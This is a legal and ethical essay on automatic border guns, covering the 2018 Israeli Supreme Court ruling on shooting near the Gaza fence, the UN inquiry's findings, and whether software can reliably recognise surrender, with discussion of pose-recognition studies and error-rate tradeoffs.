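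PCHR describes an encounter near the yellow line on 14 June 2026 in which soldiers were close enough to call out an order to two men walking with a three-year-old child. Khaled Abu Gharaba obeyed, raising his hands and sitting on the ground, and the soldiers detained him, apparently unhurt. Bahaa Abu al-Ajeen, the child's father, was frightened and ran with the child in his arms. The soldiers shot both father and child, and the child died.

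## The 2018 Israeli court ruling on shooting at people near the Gaza fence

Whether a soldier may shoot someone who approaches a fence depends on whether the conduct-of-hostilities rules, which govern fighting between enemies, or the stricter law-enforcement rules apply. In *Yesh Din and others v. Israel Defense Forces Chief of Staff* (2018), six human-rights groups challenged the Israeli army's orders for the Gaza fence, and Israel's Supreme Court had to consider both sets of rules. The ruling is mainly about human snipers, who did most of the shooting, and doesn't mention the remotely fired guns on the same fence. It still matters for those guns because their operators also need orders on whom they may shoot.

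### The protests and the petitions

On 30 March 2018, tens of thousands of Palestinians gathered near the fence to demand an end to the blockade of Gaza and the return of refugees to the places their families had lost in 1948. Ahmed Abu Artema, a poet and journalist, had suggested a non-violent march in a Facebook post that January. The organising committee included civil-society groups and several political parties, among them Hamas. Most people on the first day stayed about 300 metres from the fence, but some went closer, threw stones and burned tyres. The protests continued every Friday, and in later weeks protesters also cut barbed wire and flew burning kites that set fire to Israeli fields.

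Israel regarded the protests as a Hamas operation to break through the fence and carry out attacks under cover of the crowd. The fence was easy to cut. Coils of barbed wire lay 20 to 80 metres in front of it, and anyone who got past them could be in Israel within seconds. Soldiers stood dozens of metres from the fence, and the nearest towns were a few hundred metres away. The army brought in more than 100 sharpshooters and placed them on earth mounds for a clearer view. By mid-May, snipers had killed about 100 people, according to Just Security's *Analysis of Israel’s Supreme Court Decision Allowing Lethal Force in Gaza*.

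On 15 April, the Israeli human-rights group Yesh Din and three other groups petitioned the court to revoke any order that allowed live fire at protesters who did not endanger anyone's life. Two more groups, Adalah and Al-Mezan, asked the court to ban the use of snipers or live ammunition to disperse crowds. All six argued that the protests were civilian events and that law-enforcement rules applied even if some protesters were violent. They objected especially to orders that, as far as they knew, let soldiers shoot "central inciters" who posed no immediate danger.

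### The state's case and the secret orders

The government replied that Israel was in an armed conflict with Hamas, so the law of armed conflict applied. But it accepted that soldiers in a war also have law-enforcement tasks, such as guarding prisoners and controlling riots. Two sets of rules could therefore apply at the same protest, and soldiers had to decide which applied to each person. Law-enforcement rules were the default, but the conduct-of-hostilities rules applied to someone holding a bomb. *The Violent Riots and Attacks in the Border Area*, the government's summary of its submissions, adds that soldiers may shoot an identified member of Hamas's armed forces as a first resort.

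The government also denied that human-rights treaties bind Israel outside its territory, but said this made no practical difference because the law of armed conflict sets the same conditions for shooting at rioters. So both sides agreed that soldiers policing a protest may use live fire only as a last resort against a danger to life or limb.

The two sides disagreed about what counts as a danger to life. The government argued that a crowd can threaten lives even when no single person in it does. If thousands broke through the fence and ran towards a town, it said, soldiers might be able to stop them only by causing hundreds of casualties, so shooting a few people earlier could save lives overall.

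The army's orders were secret, but the government described them to the court. Soldiers first had to give warnings and use non-lethal means such as tear gas. If the riot still posed an actual and imminent danger, a sniper could fire at the legs of a "central rioter" or "central inciter" (below the knee, according to the government's summary). The orders did not allow live fire at people merely because they were near the fence, took part in a riot or supported Hamas.

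The judges never read the orders. The government offered to show them the text, along with intelligence and explanations, in a closed session without the petitioners. The petitioners would agree only if the judges received the text without the explanations. The judges thought the text alone would be of little use, and warned that a refusal could lead them to presume the army had acted lawfully. The petitioners still refused, so the court based its ruling on the government's description of the orders.

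### What the judges decided

The three judges unanimously dismissed the petitions on 24 May 2018, ten days after the deadliest protest. Deputy President Hanan Melcer, who wrote the main opinion, held that soldiers may in principle use potentially lethal force to disperse a mass riot that poses an actual and imminent danger to life or bodily integrity, provided the force is necessary and proportionate. He relied on an earlier Israeli ruling about soldiers who had fired at the legs of people trying to break through the Lebanese border in 2011, and he considered the danger at Gaza greater.

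Melcer refused to decide whether soldiers had followed the orders. He thought courts should be very reluctant to review a military operation, especially an ongoing one, and said he had no concrete information about the people shot or the danger they had posed. He left the question of compliance to the army's investigators. But he noted the petitioners' allegation that soldiers had hit many protesters in the upper body or the back, and expected a thorough examination.

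President Esther Hayut was more doubtful about the "central inciters". She wrote cautiously that the government's materials did not show a basis for this category in international law, and that it had not been examined in the Lebanon ruling. In her view, the law-enforcement rules protected such people in the same way as ordinary protesters. Justice Neal Hendel defended the category, arguing that it reduced harm to everyone else in the crowd.

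The court accepted that the riots had sometimes been dangerous, but it did not find that any particular shooting was lawful. The IDF's own page, *The Gaza Border Events* (2019), therefore overstates the ruling when it says the court found for the government on both the facts and the law. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Supreme Court Dismisses a Petition Against Gaza Rules of Engagement* also calls some of the court's legal positions "less than clear".

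### What the UN inquiry found

A three-person commission then investigated the shootings that the judges had declined to examine. Its findings appear in the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international commission of inquiry on the protests* (2019). Israel gave the commission no access or information, and Egypt did not let it enter Gaza. The commission held 325 interviews and meetings, some remotely, and collected more than 8,000 documents, including medical reports and drone footage. It required at least one credible direct source and independent corroboration for each factual finding. Its standard of proof, "reasonable grounds to believe", is lower than the standard for a criminal conviction.

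The commission counted 189 Palestinians killed at the protest sites between 30 March and 31 December 2018, 183 of them by live ammunition. Live fire wounded about 6,100 more. Four Israeli soldiers were injured at the protests, and a Palestinian sniper killed another soldier away from the protest sites. No Israeli civilians were reported hurt.

About four in five of the people wounded by live fire had leg wounds, which fits the orders the government had described. But of the 183 people killed by live fire, 171 were hit in the head, neck or torso. The permission to shoot at a rioter's legs cannot justify those shots if the snipers aimed where they hit. Some snipers may have missed their targets or treated the person as a fighter, and others may have broken their orders. The other 12 people killed died of leg wounds, so a bullet aimed at the legs can still kill.

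A Hamas official said that 50 of the people killed on 14 May belonged to Hamas, while the commission identified 22 of that day's dead as members of armed groups. Both figures could be right, because Hamas is a political party as well as an armed force.

Like the Israeli government, the commission applied the two sets of rules person by person, but it defined danger much more narrowly. In its detailed findings for the UN Human Rights Council, it said that a threat is imminent only if the attacker has no preparations left to make and is close enough to succeed, which means "a matter of seconds, not hours". The commission found no status of "main inciter" in international law. It also held that soldiers policing a protest may not shoot someone merely because he belongs to an armed group.

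The commission found only two incidents in which live fire might have been lawful. In one, a man in civilian clothes fired a rifle towards Israel on 14 May. In the other, Israeli forces said that a 17-year-old who crossed the fence on 12 October had approached a soldier with a knife, but witnesses disagreed about what happened. In every other case, it found reasonable grounds to believe that the live fire was unlawful.

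Israel's refusal to cooperate weakens some of these findings, because only the army could say what a particular sniper had seen or what intelligence he had. It does not undermine the evidence on the pattern of wounds, which comes largely from hospital records. It also does little to weaken the findings about people such as Fadi Abu Salmi, a man without legs whom a sniper shot in the chest as he sat in his wheelchair about 300 metres from the fence.

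The government's best answer is still its argument about crowds, which is persuasive if hundreds of people are already breaking through the fence and attacking soldiers. The argument is much weaker for someone standing far from the fence, or for an inciter whom a sniper shoots mainly to frighten the others. The government itself said that the riots posed no imminent danger most of the time, and that soldiers were not allowed to use live fire against rioters at those times.

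In a 2015 report that the commission quotes, the ICRC says an army may attack fighters who hide among rioters, but the fighters' presence doesn't turn the rioters into fighters. If soldiers cannot tell the two groups apart, the ICRC says it might be appropriate to treat the whole event as law enforcement.

### Threat, warning and planning

The United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990) sets out the law-enforcement rules in their fullest short form. Principle 9 allows officials to use firearms only to defend themselves or others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, to prevent a particularly serious crime that gravely threatens life, or to arrest someone who presents such a danger and resists, or stop him escaping. Milder means must be insufficient in every case, and officials may kill intentionally only when this is "strictly unavoidable in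 order to protect life". Principle 14 applies the same limits to violent crowds.

Principle 10 requires officials to identify themselves and warn clearly that they intend to shoot. They must give the person enough time to obey, unless waiting would put someone at undue risk or would plainly be pointless. Even if the person ignores the warning, principle 9 allows officials to shoot only if there is a threat to life.

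Israel calls the Basic Principles a non-binding policy statement meant for ordinary crime. Melcer thought they didn't fit the Gaza riots and left their legal status undecided. But a footnote in the document extends them to soldiers who exercise police powers, and the Geneva Academy's *Use of Force in Law Enforcement and the Right to Life* notes that lawyers widely regard many of their key rules as binding. Their legal status also matters less because the Israeli government itself accepted the test of last resort and danger to life.

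The planning of an operation matters as well as the moment of firing. The leading case is the European Court of Human Rights' *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1995). In 1988 British special forces shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army (IRA) in Gibraltar. According to Quimbee's *McCann v. United Kingdom*, the soldiers had heard at their briefing that the suspects could set off a car bomb by pressing a button. But the three were unarmed and carried no detonator, and their car held no bomb.

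The judges accepted that the soldiers had honestly believed they had to shoot, but they also examined whether the authorities had planned and controlled the whole operation so as to minimise the use of lethal force as far as possible. By ten votes to nine, the court found a violation of the right to life. Tan (1995), in *Killing of IRA suspects breached right to life*, reports that the court reached this finding because the authorities had made too little allowance for errors in their intelligence while deploying soldiers trained to use lethal force.

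The nine dissenting judges in *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom* thought the majority's judgment was unfair to people who had to act on incomplete information. They pointed out that the authorities knew of a planned IRA attack, and that investigators had found a car in Brussels containing explosives and a radio-controlled system. The judgment does not bind Israel, but its reasoning is useful for border guns because planners make most of the decisions about them before anyone approaches the fence.

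### Why crossing a line is not a threat to life

The state may stop and arrest a person who crosses a border illegally. But he would still have to reach a victim and attack before he could kill anyone, and he may have no weapon and no wish to hurt anybody. The crossing is at most evidence of what he might do next, and guards have to weigh it with everything else they can see.

This evidence was stronger at Gaza than at most borders, because armed groups had attacked across the fence before and Israeli towns were close to it. The government told the court that soldiers had caught about 25 Palestinians who had crossed in the previous month. Some carried weapons, and some admitted they intended to harm soldiers. Dozens of others had crossed and gone back. These figures are a good reason to intercept everyone who crosses, but they also show that soldiers could catch people on the Israeli side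 without killing them.

Hayut pointed out that Israel could not arrest people who stayed on the Gaza side. This limits what soldiers can do about a man who damages the fence and runs home, but it doesn't make him more dangerous. The European Court of Human Rights had reasoned similarly about the East Germans killed at the border.

Even in war, enemy soldiers don't become lawful targets by crossing a border, because they are lawful targets on either side of it.

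### An unarmed person who touches the fence and raises his hands

Suppose a man gets past the barbed wire in daylight, touches the fence and sets off a sensor. A soldier shouts, and the man turns towards him and raises his empty hands.

Under law-enforcement rules, the soldier must not shoot. The man threatens nobody, so the conditions of principle 9 are not met, whether or not he has raised his hands. The soldier can tell him to step back, or keep him there until a patrol arrives. If the man ignores this and starts to climb, soldiers can arrest him on the other side. The answer could change if he pulled out a grenade, or moved in a way that gave the soldier honest and reasonable grounds to think he was about to use one.

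Under conduct-of-hostilities rules, the soldier must first decide whether the man is a civilian. A civilian is protected unless he takes a direct part in the fighting. He does so if his act is likely to harm the enemy's military operations or to kill or injure protected people, would cause that harm directly, and is meant to support one side against the other. Cutting the sensors to let an armed group through could meet this test, but touching the fence does not. If in doubt, the soldier must presume the man is a civilian.

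If the man is a Hamas fighter, the soldier could have shot him without warning while he approached. Once the man raises his hands to surrender and stops any hostile act, he is hors de combat (out of the fight) and the soldier may no longer shoot him. A fighter's protection therefore depends on his making the gesture and on somebody recognising it. An unarmed civilian isn't fighting, so the law protects him whether or not he knows how to surrender.

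Two deaths the commission investigated resemble this case. Othman Hilles, aged 14, was trying to climb the fence with nothing in his hands when Israeli forces shot him in the chest. Ahmad Abu Tyoor, 16, was dancing alone about 15 metres from the fence with his hands in the air when Israeli forces shot him in the thigh. He died the next day. Law-enforcement rules protected him even though he was not surrendering, because he threatened nobody.

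If an army replaced the soldier with a gun programmed to fire at anyone who touches the fence, that rule would be unlawful under either body of law at a border where civilians come to the fence. The gun would fire as if touching the fence were a threat to life, regardless of who the person was or whether he had surrendered. Adding a recorded warning would not be enough, because some people could not hear it. Two of the men whom Israeli forces shot in the first days of the protests were deaf.

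To satisfy the law-enforcement rules, the gun would have to detect an imminent threat to life, try milder means, warn the person, allow time to obey, and check that the threat still existed before it fired. An army could program a gun to give the warning and call a patrol, but whether it may shoot depends on facts that nobody knows when the program is written. The army could not rely on a soldier's honest mistake, as Britain partly did in *McCann*, because a gun has no beliefs. A court would have to ask whether the planners had allowed for false alarms, unarmed people and people who could not hear.

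Under conduct-of-hostilities rules, an army using the gun would not have to warn enemy fighters, but it would still have to spare civilians and anyone who surrendered. Sparing them was hardly possible at Gaza, where fighters and civilians stood in the same crowd.

The Israeli government's evidence makes automatic fire at the fence harder to defend. Colonel Eran Shamir-Borer, an army lawyer, told the judges that the orders stayed the same but that which rules applied changed with events on the ground, such as the size of the threat and how rioters responded to warnings. A gun programmed in advance would have to switch between those rules without a soldier's judgement.

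An automatic gun would also make it harder for a court to separate the orders from the shooting. In 2018 the judges could accept the government's description of the orders and leave their use to commanders. With an automatic gun, the program both contains the order and carries it out. To decide whether the order was lawful, a court would have to examine what the gun does to a man with his hands up, and a government summary would not be enough for that.

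## Whether a machine can recognise surrender

How an automatic border gun responds to a man with his hands up depends on whether its software can recognise surrender. South Korea's SGR-A1 could reportedly do so, but no account of this ability includes an error rate.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015) explains in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* why it is hard for a machine to recognise surrender. He discusses the ethics but not the law. He thinks the task is possible in principle, because a sophisticated enough machine could do whatever people do, but he expected it to remain difficult for perhaps several decades.

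### What there is to recognise

Sparrow concedes that machines may become good at picking out soldiers, for instance by looking for a heat source the size of a human body within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. But to recognise surrender, the software must also detect actions such as dropping a weapon, leaving cover or raising the hands. A soldier who lays his rifle at his feet is as warm as before, wears the same uniform and is still within half a metre of a firearm.

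Signals of surrender also vary with context. The crew of a tank usually turns the turret backwards, opens the hatches and stands on or beside the vehicle. A submarine surfaces and flies a white flag. Customs also differ between countries, and the two sides may understand them differently. Sparrow concludes that recognising surrender means recognising three intentions. The person must intend to stop fighting and put himself under the enemy's control, to let the enemy know this, and to make it so clear that the enemy would be negligent or unreasonable to miss it.

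This last intention matters because surrender, like a promise, has to be expressed to take effect. A soldier who quietly puts down his rifle behind a wall has stopped fighting but has not surrendered, because the enemy could not be blamed for failing to notice.

Sparrow adds that some people only pretend to surrender, which is perfidy. A machine would therefore have to judge whether a person really intends to surrender, which is much harder than recognising a signal of surrender.

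In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, published in the Texas National Security Review, Wood (2026) replies that recognising surrender doesn't require mind-reading, because the law requires a person who surrenders to make his intention clear. The recognised gestures, such as putting a weapon on the ground and raising the hands, also tend to make fighting impossible. Wood thinks machines are well suited to recognising such patterns. The legal scholars Trabucco and Heller similarly argue in *Beyond the Ban* that a machine only has to identify which actions count as surrender. They were criticising a 2021 article, co-written by Wood, for making the question depend too much on context.

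This reply is right about the law, and it removes much of the problem of intentions. A human sentry doesn't know what a man with his hands up is thinking either. But the software still has to detect the raised hands. Wood writes that machines can reliably recognise these patterns and that some existing weapons do. His evidence for the second claim is two 2015 articles about South Korean guns, one of them by Velez-Green, and in his footnote he says only that the guns "are claimed" to have the ability.

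### Tests of pose recognition

Software that interprets gestures usually works in stages. One program finds people in the image, another marks joints such as the shoulders, elbows and wrists, and a third classifies the posture or movement. If the first program misses someone, the other two do not analyse that person's hands.

*Real-time body pose non-verbal communication with a consistency-based reliability measure* (Marcu, Costea and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of how well software classifies messages conveyed by body pose in easy conditions. The researchers filmed three people indoors acting out ten messages, such as "come to me", "go away" and "we have a deal", and reduced each body to 17 points. Twelve models recognised the right message 87% of the time on average, but one of them never recognised "go away". A manufacturer could likewise truthfully report a good average for software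 that always missed surrender.

The same group then moved the task outdoors. In *Learning to Understand Body Language from Flight through Robust 3D Avatar Placing*, Costea, Marcu and colleagues (2026) inserted filmed actors and computer-generated figures into real drone footage, at distances of 33 to 98 metres, and trained the twelve models on the combined footage. The best model recognised about 89% of the filmed actors' messages in scenes it had not been trained on. The researchers also used the test clips for validation during training, which tends to inflate the score.

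The models did much worse on new footage of a real person in the countryside and at a resort. With the best training method, they averaged 43% in the countryside and 41% at the resort, compared with about 10% for guessing. The best single result was 57%. This person was never more than about 55 metres from the camera, closer than many of the inserted figures, so the unfamiliar footage apparently lowered scores more than distance did.

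These percentages exclude anyone the software never found or kept losing, because they cover only people it had already detected in 80 consecutive frames. A gun that also locates people by radar or heat could still fire at such a person. Earlier aerial tests that Costea and colleagues cite suggest this could happen often, because pose detection collapsed between 50 and 100 metres. Their own detector did better, finding the inserted figures in 94% of frames at 90 to 100 metres. A zoom lens would help at longer distances, but the machine gun on the SGR-A1 had a range of 800 metres.

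Other studies have also had trouble with unfamiliar conditions. For *Walking Further* (2026), a study of how people walk, researchers had to label 500 video frames by hand and retrain their detector because people looked so small and unclear at night or from 40 metres away. *Video-Based Performance Evaluation for ECR Drills in Synthetic Training Environments* (2025) reports that a detector did worse on soldiers because public image collections contain few of them. In *Benchmarking 3D Human Pose Estimation Models under Occlusions* (2025), errors rose for people less than 2.5 metres from the camera, a distance rare in the training images. The errors rose even when nothing hid the body and the software received perfect positions for the joints in the image.

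More training on the right images can reduce all of these errors. But an army will find it much harder to collect images of frightened strangers surrendering at night in the snow than to film its own soldiers raising their hands on a clear day.

The angle of view matters too. *FlyPose* (2026) describes software for drones flying at up to 40 metres. The software needed special training because one part of the body often hides another when the camera looks down. A gun on a low post should have a better view than one on a tall tower or crane, although bushes and folds in the ground will hide more from it. In a test by Costea and colleagues, turning figures by up to 75 degrees increased the error in the joint positions by about a fifth. The pose of a man who turns sideways to look for the patrol may therefore be harder to recognise.

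Thermal cameras work in the dark, but their resolution is limited, other sources of heat can interfere with them, and they don't show colour. Devitt, Scholz and colleagues (2021), in *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit*, warn that a pilot using an infrared sensor may not be able to make out a coloured marking such as a red cross. A white flag may also be nearly invisible if it is as cold as the ground behind it. Bare hands should show up better than gloved ones. The tests by Marcu, Costea and their colleagues used ordinary video, so they provide little evidence of how a gun would perform at night.

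Neither group of ten messages includes surrender, so the results do not show how well software would recognise it. Raised hands are a large, simple gesture, and software may recognise them more easily than the message "we have a deal".

### What an error rate means for the people in front of the gun

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people approach an automatic gun during a war, 300 of them surrendering and 700 attacking. The gun fires at everyone the software doesn't classify as surrendering. The software misses 5% of the surrenders, so the gun fires on 15 people who are surrendering. It also wrongly classifies 2% of the attackers as surrendering, so the gun spares 14 of them. The software has classified 971 people correctly, and its maker could advertise an accuracy of 97%.

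The army can change this balance without improving the software. The classifier typically gives each person a score, and the gun holds fire if the score is above a threshold. With a lower threshold, weaker signs of surrender stop the gun, so it shoots fewer people who are surrendering but spares more attackers. The error rates in this table are also invented.

| Threshold for holding fire | Misses | Surrendering people fired on | False alarms | Attackers spared |
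|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 3 | 10% | 70 |
| Medium | 5% | 15 | 2% | 14 |
| High | 12% | 36 | 1% | 7 |

Killing someone who is surrendering does more harm than sparing an attacker, because it can't be undone. An attacker whom the gun spares still faces a fence, an alarm and perhaps a patrol, and the gun can fire later if he attacks. This is a good reason to set a low threshold for recognising surrender where soldiers are close enough to deal with the people the gun spares. An army that has moved its soldiers to the rear has more to lose from each attacker it wrongly spares, so it has a reason to raise the threshold.

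The share of surrender signals that are false also depends on how many people surrender. If only 20 of the 1,000 were surrendering, the medium setting would recognise 19 of them but also spare about 20 attackers. About half of its surrender signals would be false, even though its error rates had not changed, and guards might start to ignore them.

The example leaves out everyone who is neither attacking nor surrendering. A lost farmer may see no reason to raise his hands. Even software that recognised every surrender would let the gun shoot him, because the gun treats anyone who isn't surrendering as an attacker.

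One apparent remedy is to have the gun watch for longer before firing. If it fired only after seeing no surrender in any of three checks, a 5% chance of missing a surrender would fall to about 0.01%, assuming the errors were independent. It would then almost certainly hit none of the 300. But the extra checks would also give it more chances to mistake an attacker for someone surrendering, so it would spare about 41 attackers instead of 14.

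But errors often have a cause that persists from one check to the next. Suppose the software misses ten of the 15 people because they are wearing bulky coats or standing behind a bush, and the other five because of random flaws in the image. Three checks would probably save the five, but the gun would still fire on the other ten, even after a hundred checks.

Marcu and colleagues put a related point into mathematics. Their software forecasts how a person's movement will continue, classifies its own forecast and then repeats the process. They asked how likely a label is to be right if the software gives it *n* times in a row. Under simplifying assumptions, the probability is:

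P = 1 / (1 + *f*<sub>r</sub><sup>−*n*</sup> + 1/(*f*<sub>r</sub> × *f*<sub>g</sub>))

Here *f*<sub>r</sub> is the factor by which the classifier favours the correct label over the label most easily confused with it, and *f*<sub>g</sub> measures how strongly the forecasts favour the right kind of movement. If both are 2, the probability rises from 57% after one classification to almost 80% after ten. It can never go above 80%, because repeating the classification shrinks the middle term of the formula but not the last.

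The formula applies to forecasts, not fresh video, so an army can't use it to calculate how much it would gain from another minute of watching. It does show why repeated agreement is weak evidence when the same weakness affects every answer. In one of Costea and colleagues' tests, for example, a model trained only at close range put 315 of 325 computer-generated clips into the same class, although the clips covered a range of messages.

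New information helps more than another look at the same image. A second camera might show what is behind the bush. The software or an operator could also ask the man over a loudspeaker to step to one side or open his coat, and then judge his response.

### How good is good enough

Sparrow describes three standards that a machine might have to meet in recognising surrender. The lowest is to do as well as actual soldiers, including those who are careless or don't try. A stricter standard is to do as well as soldiers who make every reasonable effort, which is what we already expect of soldiers. The strictest is near perfection, on the grounds that people who have surrendered have a right not to be attacked and that a machine's abilities have no obvious upper limit.

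Sparrow doesn't choose between these standards. He thinks people who judge the rules of war by their results should accept the lowest one, because a machine that matched actual soldiers would do no more harm than those soldiers do, and a better one would save lives. But he thinks people who believe each surrendering person is owed a certain degree of care should demand at least the standard of reasonable effort.

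The roboticist Ronald Arkin defends comparing machines with actual soldiers, for reasons that Trabucco and Heller summarise. He argues that a machine doesn't have to protect itself, so it can wait for more information before firing. It isn't affected by fear or exhaustion and doesn't ignore facts that contradict prior expectations. He also expects machines to have better sensors than people, to combine information faster and to report crimes by the soldiers they work with.

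Plenty of evidence shows that soldiers make mistakes. Trabucco and Heller describe how American soldiers in Afghanistan mistook women cutting grass for armed men, and their sickles for guns, and opened fire, killing one woman and injuring four. They also cite an experiment in which people holding a gun were more likely to think that others were holding one. Devitt and colleagues report an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents in which military operations harmed civilians. In the vast majority, soldiers or their commanders had failed to notice civilians or had mistaken them for fighters.

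But these mistakes are about who people are, so they don't show how often soldiers miss a surrender. Without that figure, nobody can say whether a gun that misses 5% of surrenders is better or worse than a soldier. Trabucco and Heller acknowledge the wider lack of evidence and call for research comparing people and machines task by task. They conclude only that machines may eventually do better in some situations.

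Comparing an automatic gun with a soldier in battle also makes the gun look better than it should, because the alternative at a border is often a soldier in a control room, who is also out of danger and can wait before firing. Software could help that soldier instead of replacing him. *Lawful Operational Safeguards in AI Systems* (Nardacci, 2026) proposes that software should flag possible surrenders and pass doubtful cases to a person. Nardacci founded the Human Flag Association, an advocacy group that promotes such safeguards. He describes a system that labels a man with raised hands only as "still present in threat zone", after which the operator approves the attack. Software that recognises surrender is therefore useful even if a human fires every shot.

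The reasonable-effort standard seems the best fit for a border gun. It matches the legal duty to spare people whose surrender an attacker should have recognised, and it takes account of how much time and information the army had. Near-perfect recognition is a worthy aim but would be hard to prove by testing. Software that recognised all 1,000 surrenders in a test could still miss about 0.3% of real ones, or more if the test was easier than real life.

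### People who cannot raise their arms

Software trained only to find raised hands would miss people who are unconscious, too badly wounded to lift their arms, missing an arm, carrying a child or frozen in fear. Further checks by the same software would repeat the mistake. The ban on attacking people who are hors de combat also covers those whom wounds have left defenceless, even if they make no sign of surrender.

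Wood writes that whoever carries out an attack must either be able to recognise that an enemy is incapacitated or be limited to attacking people who clearly aren't. In a footnote he suggests another solution, using the weapon for a single strike so that it cannot hit the people it has just wounded. This would not work for a machine gun that fires burst after burst for months.

Wood also points out that the law judges an attacker by the information reasonably available to him, so less is expected of a pilot than of a soldier clearing a trench. A border gun is far from its target, as a pilot is, but its camera may have filmed a man walking, falling and lying still, and for longer than a soldier in a trench would have seen him.

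Some research on recognising injured people comes from rescue work. Arteaga, a NASA researcher, describes images from 30 test flights in early 2024 that are meant for training medical drones to recognise a person's stance. *ATRACT* (2026) concerns a robotic system to support casualty triage, the sorting of injured people by how urgently they need help. A rescue drone that mistakes a resting man for a casualty wastes a trip, but a gun may kill a casualty it mistakes for a man in ambush.

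The safest rule is to fire only at someone who is clearly attacking. Trabucco and Heller mention a similar solution, letting the machine choose only targets that are lawful beyond question. Under such a rule, the gun would stop after each burst and hold fire on anyone lying still. Attackers could exploit this by lying down, but they would get no closer to the fence while they lay there, and soldiers could come for them.

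### Feigned surrender as a design problem

A gun that always held fire for raised hands would be easy to exploit. Sparrow imagines troops who signal surrender whenever an autonomous weapon threatens them and start fighting again once it has moved on. A machine might easily detect that someone had started shooting after raising his hands. It would be much harder for it to handle a second surrender by the same unit, because before firing it would have to be very sure that both surrenders were tricks.

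Trabucco and Heller quote the reply that weaker forces have feigned protected status against human soldiers for centuries, so the problem isn't unique to machines. They accept that people may be better at detecting such tricks, but want research to settle the question.

A border gun has an advantage over a drone here because it stays in place and can hold fire while it keeps watching. Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, included a "target-surrendered" rule in a design for controlling autonomous weapons. Under this rule, the weapon keeps tracking someone who has obeyed a demand to surrender but doesn't attack him. If two of the weapon's rules conflict, the software cancels both and waits for new data. This was only a design on paper, but the principle is sound. A person could lose the protection by committing a hostile act, but not merely because he was suspected of lying.

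Arkin's point about self-preservation supports this kind of restraint. A sentry who trusts a false surrender may be killed, but an army can replace a gun it loses. The soldiers who come out to collect the person are still in danger, so the loudspeaker could tell him to stop well away from the gun and show that he is unarmed before they approach.

The army would also have to be careful about retraining the gun's software on recordings of false surrenders. The software might begin to give less weight to raised hands in general, and the gun could then kill someone who was surrendering honestly.

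### Four ways round the problem

Sparrow considers four ways of using autonomous weapons that cannot reliably recognise surrender. One is to make the weapon request permission from a person. He objects that the weapon would have to do this before every attack to protect people who surrender. It would then be useless when communications failed or events moved too fast for a human, and armies most want autonomy in those situations. These objections are weaker at a border, where a cable can connect the gun to its operator, a person on foot gives the operator some time to decide, and the gun can hold fire if the connection breaks.

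Another remedy is to limit the weapon's targets or ammunition. It could attack only other machines, people who are shooting, or the enemy's weapons. John Canning, an early participant in the American debate, imagined machines that destroyed soldiers' rifles with diamond-tipped saws. Sparrow thinks such limits would make the weapons much less useful, since soldiers would soon learn to stop shooting when one came near. Aiming at a weapon can also kill the person beside it. "Non-lethal" ammunition can kill too, and someone who has surrendered has a right not to be hit by that either.

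Soldiers could also carry beacons that transmit an agreed surrender signal. Sparrow finds this plausible for ships, aircraft and tanks but not for every foot soldier, and wildly implausible for rebel groups. The scheme would require a new rule that anyone without a working beacon remains a target. Defectors could hardly ask their own army for a beacon, and refugees would not know that they needed one.

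*A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2023) proposes nearly the reverse, in which manufacturers would put a radio tag in every portable weapon and an autonomous weapon would spare anyone who wasn't carrying one. This would be safer for refugees because people without any equipment would be spared. But armies would have to fit tags to all existing weapons, and a fighter who removed his tag would count as protected. A man who had just put his rifle down might also be too close to its tag for the sensor to tell that he was no longer holding it.

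Hinck and colleagues also want software to recognise surrendering and wounded people from their posture, but they report no test of it. For hospitals and military medical tents, they suggest radio signals with digital certificates, which a body such as the ICRC could issue and revoke. They admit that armies would be tempted to misuse a signal that can stop an attack, and that an enemy could jam it. Devitt and colleagues discuss the Whiteflag protocol, a related system for exchanging messages about protected people and places. Such systems could help a hospital whose staff know the technology, but they would be of little use to a lone person trying to surrender at a border fence.

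Sparrow's preferred remedy is to use autonomous weapons only where surrender rarely happens or is easy to recognise. Aircraft in flight have no widely agreed way to surrender, and a submarine has to surface or send a message. Armies could then use the weapons in far fewer kinds of fighting. Sparrow considers foot soldiers in towns or jungle the hardest case. Cleared ground in front of a border gun makes people easier to see, but the gun still has to recognise the gestures of individuals on foot, some of whom aren't soldiers.

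### A gun left switched on for months

If none of these remedies is in place, Sparrow thinks much depends on how tightly the weapon is constrained. A tightly constrained weapon has only a few possible targets, which the person launching it is already watching, and it strikes soon after launch. His example is a torpedo, which may travel for up to about 40 minutes. If the target ship surrenders in that time and the torpedo still sinks it, he considers this a tragedy but not a war crime, because the person who fired had checked the target.

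An autonomous weapon may wait or travel for a long time, then attack targets that nobody had seen when it was launched. Sparrow imagines an underwater drone that attacks every military ship in a wide area. The person who launches it can estimate how likely it is to hit a ship that has surrendered, but no human checks whether the particular ship it attacks has done so. If attackers owe reasonable care to each person they might kill, a low average risk may not be enough. Using the weapon may also count as denying quarter, depending on whether the ban on denying quarter requires armies to protect the opportunity to surrender or only forbids them to take it away on purpose.

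Sparrow measures a weapon's leash from the moment a person releases the weapon. For an automatic border gun, this is when a soldier switches on the automatic mode. At that moment, nobody has seen or assessed a person who will arrive three months later. The gun is therefore on a long leash by this measure, though its owner might call the leash tight because the bullets arrive within a second or two.

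Sparrow compares long-leash weapons with mines, which may go off long after soldiers lay them, even if the victim has surrendered. Critics can point out that the people who lay mines don't control whom the mines hit. Defenders can reply that anti-tank mines and tethered naval mines remain legal although they cannot recognise surrender. Sparrow doesn't think the comparison settles the matter and admits he is still conflicted.

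For a border gun, however, the comparison with mines supports the critics. The mines that defenders cite are meant for tanks and ships, while the gun targets people on foot, as anti-personnel mines do. Anyone who wants to surrender at the border has to walk into the gun's field of fire. The army knows this when it switches the gun on, so it cannot treat a surrender there as unforeseeable.

An army can put the gun under closer human control. Control is tightest when an operator looks at each person and approves each shot. An operator who can only interrupt the gun adds control only while he is paying attention. The automatic mode could also switch itself off after an hour unless an officer checked the ground and renewed it. That would at least prevent a decision made in the spring from leading to a death in the autumn, but a person who arrived ten minutes after the check would still depend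 on the software to recognise his surrender.

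## Soldiers who surrendered to drones and ground robots

Soldiers have surrendered to machines since at least 1991, but in nearly every documented case a person was watching through the camera. These cases are therefore poor evidence of whether software could recognise a gesture of surrender, though they are better evidence of what has to happen once someone has recognised it.

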